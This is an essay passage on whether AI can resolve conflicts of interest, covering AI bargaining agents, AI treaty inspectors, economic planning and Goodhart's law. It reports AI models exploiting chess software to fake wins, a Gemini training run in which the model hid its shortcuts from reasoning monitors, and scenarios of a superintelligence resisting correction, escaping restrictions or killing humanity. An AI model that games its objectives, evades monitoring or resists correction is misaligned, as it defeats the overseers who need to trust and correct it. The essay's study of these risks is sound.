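AI has been very successful with technical problems. Mozilla said in 2026 that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 security flaws found with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The company had every reason to fix them and didn't need to persuade anyone, because only attackers gain from a security flaw.

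*What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a 2025 draft paper from Stellenbosch University, argues that problems like climate change persist partly because solving them requires huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests. It warns that there may be no solution that works, is morally acceptable to everyone and arrives in time. It therefore rejects using more energy on AI now in the hope that AI will repair the climate later. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued for building AI data centres because, he says, the world will miss its climate goals anyway.

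The paper's doubts about the technology have held up less well. It questions whether fluency with language could lead to other abilities that matter. AI agents have since become skilled programmers, though that won't make fishing nations agree on a quota.

An invention can sometimes end a conflict by making the better choice cheap. On the fish farmers' lake, each owner lost $1 a month to their own farm's waste. If an AI designed a filter that cost 50 cents a month, every owner would install one out of self-interest, and the lake would be clean without any rules. If the AI only reduced the cost from $300 to $10 a month, each owner would still gain $9 a month by switching the filter off. The farms would still need an enforced rule, but it would be much easier to agree on. Affordable substitutes for CFCs similarly helped governments protect the ozone layer.

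By Ord's estimates, the most purely technical dangers are among the smallest. No country would object to deflecting an asteroid, but the chance of an existential catastrophe from all natural threats together is only about 1 in 10,000 a century. Nuclear war is about ten times as likely to cause one, and the main obstacle to reducing that risk is political, since governments already know how to dismantle a warhead. Engineered disease is the largest of these risks, and it is both a technical and a political problem. AI could help to detect an outbreak and design a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone start one.

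Curing ageing, which is central to Bostrom's argument, is mostly a technical problem. People would still disagree about when to take the risk, since the old and the ill can't wait as long as the young and healthy. They might also fight over who gets the treatment. One LessWrong reader imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would receive it. Average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and on Bostrom's simplest calculation, launching the AI would be worth a risk of no more than about 1 in 80,000.

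## Using AI to strike bargains, enforce agreements or plan the economy

Conflicts of interest are hard to settle because the parties have to accept a deal and then keep to it. Some writers hope that AI can help with this without ruling anybody. AI agents could bargain on people's behalf, or check that governments keep their promises. A more radical idea is to let computers plan the economy, so that companies no longer need to compete.

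### Paying the neighbours

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle an externality themselves if bargaining costs them little. For example, a factory's neighbours could pay it to stop emitting smoke, or the factory could pay them to put up with it, and they will choose whichever costs less overall. In practice, the people affected rarely manage to find one another, agree on terms and hold everyone to them. The 1,000 fish farmers would need 499,500 agreements if every pair made its own.

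In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier thinks AI could remove most of the cost of bargaining. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In his proposal, everyone would have an AI agent that learned what they wanted and bargained with millions of other agents in moments. He argues that governments rely on blunt rules because negotiation is too slow, and that prices set by agents could replace many of those rules.

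One of Krier's examples is a diesel truck choosing its route. Suppose, with invented figures, that a short cut through a street of 40 homes would save the trucking company $6. In 38 of the homes the fumes are a minor nuisance, and 5 cents per home would make up for them. The other two families each have a child with asthma, and each wants at least $3. The residents' agents ask the truck's agent for the total, $7.90, so the truck takes the long way round. The next day one of those two families is on holiday and asks for nothing. The price falls to $4.90, the truck's agent pays it, and the company saves $1.10 by using the short cut. A ban on trucks would have stopped this second trip, which left nobody worse off.

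So far the residents have had a right to clean air. If the company has a right to use the street instead, the residents must pay it to keep the truck away. On the first day they would pay up to $7.90 and the company would accept anything over $6, so the truck still goes round. Coase's result is that if bargaining is free, the truck takes the same route whoever has the right, and the right only determines who pays.

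The result fails if people can't afford to pay what clean air is worth to them. If each of the two families can spare only 50 cents, the street can raise $2.90, and the truck drives past the children. The same families would have kept the truck out if they owned the right to clean air. Poverty can also make people sell a right too cheaply, as when a farmer lets a factory pollute his land because he needs cash now. Krier accepts that somebody must decide who starts with which rights, and would leave that to courts and democratic politics. But he also describes today's democratic institutions as slow and captured by special interests, so the bargaining would start from decisions made by the institutions it is meant to improve on.

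Some people would also have better agents than others. A reader on the website of the Cosmos Institute, which published the essay, objected that contracts for everything might therefore favour the rich. Krier suggests that governments could give everyone a basic agent, as they provide lawyers for poor defendants, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Phones may be a poor comparison, because some of the best AI models in late 2026 scored higher at their most expensive settings. *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists on markets with AI agents, adds that companies will design these agents and make money from them. A shopping website's free agent, for example, might not search thoroughly for lower prices on other sites.

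### Holdouts and free riders

One stubborn person can block a deal that needs everybody's consent. Krier imagines a developer who has to win over every homeowner in a neighbourhood. Each owner privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer at a common price. Owners still have a reason to exaggerate, although Krier thinks this scheme removes it. Suppose ten owners would each accept $20,000, and the project is worth $300,000 to the developer. If one owner asks for $29,000, the common price has to rise to $29,000, the developer still agrees, and every owner gets an extra $9,000. If one asks for $31,000, the total exceeds what the project is worth to the developer, and a project that would have benefited everyone fails.

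Suppose a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private, and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can then guarantee that they make every worthwhile deal, unless an outsider subsidises it. The theorem holds however skilled the negotiators are. AI agents might escape it if they could prove their owners' true valuations, but an owner who hoped to gain by bluffing would not allow that.

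Krier also suggests taxing whatever price an owner names. At 1 per cent, someone who claimed their home was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also mean higher taxes for people who name a high price because they are fond of their homes.

The fish farmers are more likely to be tempted to stay out of a deal. Their agents could write a contract under which every farm runs its filter as long as all 1,000 owners sign. If the owners believed one refusal would end the deal, they would all sign, since $700 a month is better than nothing. But if one owner refuses, the other 999 can still earn $699 each by going ahead. They probably will, so each owner is again tempted to stay out.

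DiGiovanni suggests in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. If the farmers' agents could commit never to go ahead without the last farm, its owner would no longer gain by staying out. But the last owner's agent could likewise commit to signing only for $600,000 a month. The others would gain slightly more than that from the deal, so they might give in. If two agents made such demands at once, there would be no deal.

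### People who cannot bargain

People who haven't been born yet have no agents to bargain for them, and Krier's essay doesn't discuss them. A power station could compensate everyone alive for its carbon emissions and still leave much of the damage to people living in 2200. A government could appoint an AI trustee for future generations and give it money and a right to refuse deals, but present voters would have to pay for the trustee and decide its goals. The lack of representation for future generations is a serious gap in any plan to reduce existential risk, because they have the most to lose from extinction.

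Bargains also need someone to enforce them. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* describes AI arbitrators, which could settle disputes too small to justify a lawyer's fee. But if the trucking company ignores the arbitrator, Krier accepts that a court has to make it pay. He also accepts that the state must simply forbid some things, because nobody can agree a price with a terrorist who wants to release a virus. This is a large concession, because although agents might reduce noise and smoke, governments would still have to deal with most threats to human survival.

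Governments are hard to bargain with too. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power, because no higher court can hold them to it. Rival countries have the same problem when they bargain with each other.

### Agreements that both sides can check

*Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes an AI negotiator that could simulate thousands of hours of talks and test a vast number of possible agreements before proposing one. The article cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that leaders often go to war, even though a settlement would leave both sides better off, because they have trouble sharing information or making promises that the other side believes. A clever negotiator can find the settlement, but the two governments still need a way to check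 that both are keeping to it.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* suggests that secure AI systems could act as trusted intermediaries. Suppose two countries agree not to train any AI above a certain size, but neither will let the other's inspectors see its secrets. They could jointly build an AI inspector, let it read everything in a data centre and report only "compliant" or "violation", and then erase the inspector. Both countries would need to be sure that nobody had tampered with it.

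It would not find a data centre that a country had hidden. But the largest data centres are harder to hide, because they use enormous amounts of electricity and need specialised chips that very few factories can make. Governments could track the chips as they leave the factory.

The best-known trial of AI as a mediator dealt with much milder disputes. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study in *Science* of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in Britain met in small groups and each wrote down an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements meant to win everyone's support, then revised its draft after the group ranked and criticised them. In experiments involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and their views tended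 to move closer together. However, the human mediators were other participants, and professionals might have done better. Participants also didn't have to give anything up to endorse a statement, unlike a government that agrees to give up weapons in an arms treaty.

### A treaty that enforces itself

Scott Alexander, who wanted a Gardener in 2014, later helped to imagine a more limited machine ruler. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), the United States and China each have a superintelligence and are close to war. The two AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, to carry out a peace agreement, and both countries agree to replace their old systems with it. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would be feasible once people knew how to align a superintelligence, because anyone who could make one follow a company's rulebook could make it follow a treaty.

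Cheating becomes harder as the replacement proceeds, so neither government has to rely on the other's goodwill. A country that backs out when 30 per cent of its systems already run the new AI has to fight those systems as well as all of its rival's. If the country has hidden a data centre, its own machines will search for it.

In the scenario's darker ending, however, the treaty is a sham. Neither superintelligence shares human values, and their compromise is between their own goals. Consensus-1 inherits those goals, waits until robots have built a vast economy, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

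*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario, describes a less deadly treaty and its drawbacks in more detail. Manufacturing enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which throws the economy into disarray. Humanity survives, but three AIs have divided up outer space without the public's knowledge, and the one that serves the United States and its allies gets only a quarter.

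These stories are fiction, so they aren't evidence of how likely either outcome is, but they show a weakness in the idea. If people can't tell whether their own AI is aligned, they can't tell whose interests it is protecting when it drafts a treaty. An enforcer that can overpower everyone who signed is also a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Its instructions would be narrower than the Gardener's and so easier to agree on, but a mistake in them could be just as hard to undo.

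Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a treaty that would begin before anyone builds a superintelligence. As Rodriguez and Cox explain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China would ban the sudden leaps in ability that could come from AI doing its own research. They would also publish what happens inside the largest training centres and let companies in several countries reach similar levels of AI ability. Superintelligence would then arrive around 2040 instead of within a few years. The plan depends on both governments signing while each still hopes to win the race, but it doesn't depend on a machine too clever for people to check.

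### Helping the wrong people cooperate

AI tools that help fish farmers enforce an agreement to run their filters and keep a lake clean could just as easily help them enforce an agreement to halve output and double prices. Cartels often collapse because members secretly sell more than they agreed to, and AI monitoring would catch those who did. Some AI agents may learn to collude without anyone asking them to.

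*Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, Forethought's post about the same tools, calls a general effort to speed them up "somewhat fraught" and recommends choosing projects carefully. 80,000 Hours warns that a group with better tools than everyone else could use them to seize power, but guesses that people with really malicious intentions are not that common. That guess is only partly reassuring, because businesspeople can join a cartel without malice, simply because they want higher profits.

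Better cooperation within a group can also make competition between groups fiercer. An alliance whose members agree on how to share costs can build weapons faster than one whose members quarrel, and its enemies then have to catch up. Unless one agreement covers every group, the result is Alexander's trap with fewer and larger competitors. Verification could make such a contest less dangerous. If an alliance could prove that its new system was only for defence, its rivals would have less reason to respond with missiles.

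### Whether anyone could calculate a plan

Planning would replace competition between companies with decisions by one organisation. In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners could not make those decisions well. Suppose a railway needs a bridge, which engineers could build from steel or concrete. In a market they would compare the prices. If the state owns every steelworks and cement factory, nobody trades these materials freely, so they have no real prices. The planners then can't tell which bridge would use up less of what the rest of the economy needs.

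In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set prices itself. The board would raise the price of steel during a shortage and lower it when steel piled up in warehouses. Hayek's 1945 essay on prices and scattered knowledge was partly an answer to them. The whole argument became known as the socialist calculation debate.

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks how long it would take to compute a plan for an economy. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had developed a method for this, now called linear programming. Planners list the inputs each product requires, such as cloth and labour, the amount of each input available, and the value of each product. A computer then finds the most valuable set of products the country can make with those inputs. With the best general methods Shalizi knew of, the computing time grows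 roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide, so doubling the number of quantities makes the calculation take about 11 times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumes that a computer could plan that many quantities in one second. But a winter coat in Moscow is no use to someone in Smolensk, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different products. If a product spoils or people need it at a particular time, planners also have to treat it as a different product on different dates.

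The table shows how quickly this becomes unmanageable. Its last column assumes that computers and methods together become 43 million times faster. They did so for one production-planning problem, which would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003.

| Places and dates for each product | Quantities to decide | Time at Shalizi's starting speed | Time if 43 million times faster |
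|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 million | 1 second | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 100 | 1.2 billion | 116 days | A quarter of a second |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years | 12 minutes |
| 1 million | 12 trillion | 32 trillion years | 740,000 years |

A better method could help even more than faster computers. If computing time grew only in proportion to *n*, the plan in the bottom row would take 12 days at Shalizi's starting speed. He knew of no such method, but in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), a reply to critics, he says the difficulty is one of scale, not principle. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had claimed that planning was already easy enough. Shalizi answers that Cockshott's method only adds up the resources a plan needs, once someone has decided what to make and how.

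Linear programming also assumes that costs rise in proportion to output, which isn't always true in real production. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if the plane is nearly empty, so carrying twice as many passengers doesn't cost twice as much. No known method quickly solves every large problem with fixed costs like these. Markets handle fixed costs badly too, since high ones are one reason monopolies form.

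Planners might divide the work among many computers, each responsible for a few industries. But every industry needs workers, so the computers would have to negotiate over them. Shalizi observes that each computer would then be very much like a firm, and together they would be very much like a market. Trading would at least be quicker than central planning. In one model he cites, the time traders need to approach stable prices grows only with the square of the economy's size. An economy 1,000 times as large would take a million times as long to settle, compared with about 30 billion times as long for a central plan.

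### Whose plan it would be

A computer can't plan production until someone tells it how many towels are worth giving up for one more nappy. A company can compare the profits from each, but planners who set all the prices also decide what is profitable, so they can't use profit as a guide. Kantorovich had planners fix the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, but they still had to make the same choice, only earlier.

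Voters could choose between short summaries of rival plans. Officials would then fill in millions of details, which would also reflect somebody's preferences. AI agents that knew each person's tastes, like the ones Krier imagines, could give planners much better information, but they couldn't decide how much one person's wishes should count against another's.

People are also often wrong about what they will want. Shalizi thinks any plan needs a constant flow of information about what people actually choose, and says nobody has proposed a substitute that provides this as well as the market does. But he thinks markets favour the rich, and he would like people to have roughly similar amounts to spend. He regrets finding planning unworkable, because he expects the people who benefit most from capitalism to take more and more if no other system threatens to replace it.

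### Whether planners would hear the truth

Even a perfect calculation won't produce a useful plan if the figures are false. Soviet managers had good reasons to hide what their factories could do. If a factory could make 10,000 pairs of shoes but its manager admitted to only 8,000, next year's target would be easier to reach. Shalizi sees no good mathematical solution to this. Even honest figures could be messy. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, Said (2016) quotes a planning researcher who complained of spending 90 per cent of his time cleaning data.

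AI would help with part of this by using cameras and sales records to count shoes without asking the manager. But it couldn't easily estimate how many shoes the factory could have made, or detect an improvement that a worker thought of but kept quiet about because it would only mean a higher target.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI weakens Hayek's argument more than this suggests. AI can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it lets the headquarters process far more of that data. In their model, a central office and local managers decide who should own a chain of businesses such as cafés. Managers who own their cafés work harder to learn local tastes, because they keep some of the benefit even if they fall out with the central office. Central ownership makes it easier to coordinate the cafés. Once the central office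 can obtain the local knowledge, central ownership is sure to be more productive if:

λ > (*N* / *K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1)]

*N* is the number of cafés, *K* is how many the central office can keep track of, and λ is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes with central coordination, while α is the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could get alone. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If the central office can follow 20 cafés, λ has to be more than about 6, but if AI lets it follow all 100, the threshold falls to about 1.2.

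Some companies moved in this direction long before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told shops when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Information technology probably contributed, but other causes, such as weaker enforcement of competition law, may have too.

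In his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could have the opposite effect. In a café chain, the central office often has the rarer knowledge, such as how to forecast demand or manage suppliers, while the local manager follows a manual. An independent café owner with a good AI could do without the central office. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it at developing new products. He also doubts that we can learn much about Hayek and socialism from a model of one firm. This doubt is reasonable, because a badly run chain loses customers to its rivals, while a planner in charge of the whole economy has no rivals.

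### The planner's power

A planner that made no errors in calculation and received only accurate information would still be dangerous, because people would depend on it for almost everything. Someone who criticises a private employer can look for work elsewhere, but if the state is the only employer, a critic may never work again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig worry about a milder form of this under capitalism. Very large companies can afford more lobbyists, and companies whose AI systems also choose what people read can influence voters directly. People might also study less if machines made most of the decisions, and would then be less able to hold anyone to account.

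Some of these dangers could be smaller in a planned economy with elections, independent courts and a free press. But a national plan would end competition only inside one country. Soviet planning, for example, never stopped the arms race with the United States. Ending competition between countries would require either a treaty that the rivals could enforce on each other or one planner with authority over all of them.

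## Why strong optimisation may be dangerous whatever does it

A planner with authority over every country would have no rivals, but it would still need some measure of how well it was doing, as would Alexander's Gardener. If hard optimisation makes almost any measure unreliable, a machine that replaced the market would do damage too.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Goodhart's law began as a 1975 remark about monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. He observed that statistical patterns tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it.

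*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that the researchers David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant found behind the law. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, happens because a proxy is only partly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best player. A coach who knows how weakly height predicts skill can allow for this.

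In extremal Goodhart, the connection between the measure and the goal no longer holds at extreme values. Among people who drink between one and three litres of water a day, those who drink more might be healthier, but somebody who drank 20 litres in a day would probably die. This failure is harder to anticipate because it doesn't show up in data from the normal range.

Causal Goodhart comes from mistaking a symptom for a cause. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, suppose that a chatbot's longer answers tend to be better because informative answers need more words. If developers then reward length, they get longer answers that are no more informative.

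Adversarial Goodhart requires a person or machine to manipulate the proxy deliberately, as Soviet managers did when they hid what their factories could make. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to do this, and warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones. Three years later, *Take Goodhart Seriously* cited an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 had to beat a chess engine. When the models judged that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

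### When a harder search makes things worse

An inaccurate proxy can still be worth optimising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats a score *M* as the sum of the real goal *G* and an error ξ. Suppose an employer uses such a score to choose between job candidates. If *G* and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate who scores 4 points above average can be expected to be about 2 points better than average. The employee will usually be less good than the score suggested, but choosing a higher scorer still tends to get a better employee.

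The result changes if huge errors are much more common than huge merit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the highest scores then come mostly from error, and that among the top scorers, higher scores go with lower real value.

Suppose a million people sit a test for one job. A hundred of them have stolen the answers and get full marks, and so does one honest candidate. If the employer picks at random from the top half, the chance of hiring a cheat is 1 in 5,000. If the employer picks from the top 1 per cent, it is 1 in 100. If the employer accepts only full marks, it is 100 in 101. The chance rises because the optimisation pressure increases, while the test and the candidates stay the same.

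### A hundred units to divide

Goodhart's law can also do harm without cheating, if the proxy leaves out something people value. Suppose a company divides 100 units of effort between output, *x*, and safety, *y*. People value the result at √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of either is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only output.

| Output (*x*), which is also the proxy | Safety (*y*) | True value if it is √*x* + √*y* | True value if it is ln *x* + ln *y* |
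|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | Falls without limit |

At first, raising the proxy also raises the true value. When output is 20, moving one unit from safety to output adds about 0.11 to the true value through higher output and takes away about 0.06 through lower safety. At 50 the gain and the loss are equal. At 90 the same move adds about 0.05 and takes away about 0.16. The proxy rises the whole time, so a manager who watches only output has no reason to stop at 50. This holds whether the pressure comes from shareholders, a planning ministry or a machine.

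In the square-root column, ignoring safety completely still leaves 71 per cent of the best possible value. The last column replaces the square roots with natural logarithms, which fall without limit as safety approaches zero. Going from 99 to 99.99 then raises output by 1 per cent and wipes out all the remaining value. So the harm depends heavily on how bad it is to lose what the proxy ignores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, people care about several features of the world, and a robot's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, the goal never changes, and the robot pushes it as far as it can go. If the robot settles on a final state, every feature that its goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. Whatever the robot's method, and whichever features the goal includes, people eventually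 become worse off than any level one cares to name, provided two conditions hold:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns, like those in the table, usually have this effect.
- At least one neglected feature can fall low enough to do that much harm.

The logarithm column meets both conditions, but the square-root column fails the second because safety can't fall below zero and zero safety is survivable. Laws often work by raising lower limits like this one. A minimum wage, for instance, limits how far an employer can cut pay to raise profit.

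Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a website whose operators value advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, variety and the well-being of its community. The robot's goal includes only two of these. Whichever two it includes, the overall outcome improves for a while and then becomes worse than at the start.

The proposed remedies are to stop the robot from affecting anything its goal doesn't mention, or to let people revise the goal as they go. Revision works if the robot wastes nothing, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them change its goal. In the table, people who checked after every few units could tell the robot to start counting safety at 50.

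### Whether the worst case is the default

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that people should expect the harmful kind of Goodhart's law by default. Training is never perfect, so a model never quite satisfies its official objective, and the objective never quite captures what its developers want. Whether the gap is harmless depends on how extreme the errors can become. Nobody can measure that without a mathematical description of what people want, which developers don't have. Developers therefore can't know in advance when more optimisation will start to do harm, so the paper recommends limiting it, either by stopping training early or by restricting the size of the model.

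The premises are sound, but not knowing which case applies doesn't make the worst case the most likely. The known proofs also cover only particular families of probability distributions. And developers can't know where to set the limit if nobody knows where the breaking point is. They would have to find it by watching for problems, which is safe only if the early problems are small and visible.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies goals that reward outcomes however the machine achieves them. A robot that moves at random falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the whole world to achieve it. Under the paper's conditions, catastrophe comes from great competence, and a designer who didn't limit that competence could prevent catastrophe only by supplying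 an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The paper also proves that limiting the machine's abilities by the right amount both avoids disaster and produces valuable results.

Profit, too, rewards an outcome whatever the method, so societies also have laws against particular actions, such as fraud and dumping waste. Marklund and colleagues contrast goals based on outcomes with goals based directly on a machine's actions, as when developers train it to imitate people. However, a machine that imitates people can't cure a disease that no human knows how to cure.

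### Why extinction is hard to model

A bad outcome may fall well short of extinction. *Extinction Risks from AI*, by Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, defines "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any stated goal to the extreme would kill everyone. The paper takes no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It could be true even if no one ever builds a machine powerful enough to test it.

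One argument starts from the fact that ideas like "happy" or "alive" are hard to define exactly. A machine with an imperfect goal would have reason to take things apart for resources, including many that people need to live. People might also object, which would give the machine a reason to remove them first. Restrictions would fail because a powerful enough machine could manipulate people into acting for it, copy itself, dismantle the barriers or do something nobody had foreseen.

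A model useful for evaluating the extinction argument must contain whatever that argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to a dispute about whether a rocket might miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A diagram with a stationary Moon can't settle it. The model therefore needs people whose welfare depends on many smaller things, rather than an explicit option to cause harm. The machine must be able to dismantle almost anything, including the barriers meant to hold it, and extinction must be possible. The model must also be simple enough for experts to find the machine's best strategy and prove that it is the best. The real world meets the other conditions but is far too complicated to analyse this way, and most models that are simple enough leave out something essential.

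The example of the 100 units of effort fails almost all these tests. Safety in that example is only a number, and no value of *x* kills anybody. The example shows how a proxy can help at first and then harm, but not whether the harm would be fatal. Experiments can't safely answer that question either, because a direct test would need a machine that might kill everyone. Kovarik and colleagues therefore think that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it exists. Their conclusion counts against being sure of extinction as much as it counts against dismissing the risk.

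### Google's accidental penalty

Smaller failures are easy to observe. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Many AI models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to catch cheating, such as code written to pass a test without solving the problem.

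Over the run, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent, but it did not cheat less. The share of shortcuts it failed to mention in its written reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent, so someone who relied on that reasoning would have missed more of them by the end. A factory fined for every spill it reports would likewise tend to report fewer spills.

According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common during training. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often, so the penalty is probably why it mentioned them less in the original run. This was one small run that Google did not use in any product, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger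 models.

The company responded by limiting its own optimisation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi quotes the company's policy of not training directly against the systems that monitor a model's reasoning, and its appeal to the rest of the industry to keep that reasoning informative. A developer who ignored the appeal could produce a model whose reasoning looked cleaner, and customers would have trouble telling the difference.

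### A Gardener with a slightly wrong goal

Google could compare two runs and change its methods. People can also correct a market from outside. A government could, for example, fine the fish farmers who switched off their filters. A singleton that maximised a slightly wrong goal would repeat the market's failure, with no rival to check it and nobody outside it strong enough to fine it. It would also have a reason to resist correction, because almost any change to its goal would make the future worse as judged by its current goal.

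How much this matters depends on what "slightly wrong" means. If the machine in the table gave safety 90 per cent of its correct weight, it would choose about 55 units of output and 45 of safety. The true value would be 14.12, barely below the best possible 14.14. If it left safety out altogether, the true value would fall to 10, which is 29 per cent below the best possible.

Most of Yudkowsky's examples of fragile values involve leaving one out. A future without boredom might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever, and a future without consciousness might have nobody in it to enjoy anything. Carlsmith cites the researcher Katja Grace's objection that these are special ways of being slightly wrong. But Yudkowsky also believes that small changes in a definition of happiness would quickly destroy most of its value. The argument for this, called extremal Goodhart, is that two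 goals that match in familiar situations might diverge in the strange ones a superintelligence could create. If they had nothing in common there, the best world by one standard would be no better than a random world by the other. Carlsmith points out that anyone who argues this way still has to explain when and why the goals would diverge.

### Whether human values would pass the test

If a goal has to be exactly right to be safe under strong optimisation, human goals may not be safe either. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat the best experience for ever, or live in a machine that simulated a perfect life. By Yudkowsky's standards, those friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they ruled the universe. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about most everyday questions.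 But with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might empty it of life.

Alexander has made the same point with the San Francisco area's trains. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland you can take any line, because they all follow the same route, but further on they separate and end in different cities. Moral theories similarly agree about stealing from the poor but disagree wildly about what to do with a galaxy. This is awkward for his own proposal, because "human values" would then refer to what moral theories agree on in familiar cases, and a Gardener would have to make decisions far outside those cases.

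Carlsmith says nobody has defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. Taken to its conclusion, distrust of anyone with different values would extend even to one's own future self, whose values might change after reading a good book, and would leave only one's present self fit to rule.

Carlsmith rejects that conclusion. He thinks many people would create a far better world than one full of paperclips, and that much of the problem comes from imagining any agent as dictator of the universe. People with different values already live together, largely because none of them has that much power. One reader adds that population growth would be a disaster for us if every powerful being with different values made our lives worse, and it plainly isn't.

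But sharing power among several machines would not be enough. If one wanted only staples and another only drawing pins, they might keep each other in check and still have no use for people. Carlsmith concludes that those with good values need at least enough power to protect themselves, but need not rule everything. That is a reason to prefer a world of many strong parties to Alexander's Gardener, provided people remain one of them.

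### Whether a better goal would solve the problem

Defenders of optimisation reply that the goal is at fault. A machine that maximised √*x* + √*y* would stop at 50 units of each without any supervision, and a weaker machine would do worse. Strong optimisation is also harmless if the optimiser can affect very little. A chess program searches hard for a win, but it can only move pieces. OpenAI's o3 had the same goal and could also interfere with the software. This is a good argument for giving powerful machines narrow jobs, but it doesn't apply to the Gardener, whose job covers everything.

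Another reply is that a machine could learn people's values instead of relying on a written list. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the AI to score well by those predictions. This captures many preferences that nobody could write down. But the predictions are a proxy too, and people sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The proof by Marklund and colleagues covers goals that a machine learns from such comparisons as well as those that programmers write.

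A machine would be safer if it allowed for the possibility that its goal was wrong. Suppose the machine with 100 units assigns a 50 per cent probability to people not caring about safety at all. To do as well as possible on average, it would keep 20 units for safety, and the true value would be 13.4, only 5 per cent below the best possible. This requires the machine to give some probability to safety mattering, but not certainty.

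Uncertainty about what people want also gives a machine a reason to ask them. For example, a machine might value a dam at 10 if people want it and −30 if they don't, and estimate an 80 per cent chance that they do. Building without asking has an expected value of 2. If asking subtracts 1 and people can refuse, asking first has an expected value of 7. But if the machine's estimate rises to 99 per cent, building without asking has an expected value of 9.6 and asking first only 8.9, so it would stop asking. If its estimate were wrong, nobody would have the chance to object.

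### Optimising only mildly

Since no goal is certain to be right, some researchers would rather limit how hard a machine pursues its goal. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design called a quantiliser. It ranks ordinary plans, such as those human engineers might suggest, by the proxy. It then picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*, whereas a maximiser would take the best plan it could find anywhere.

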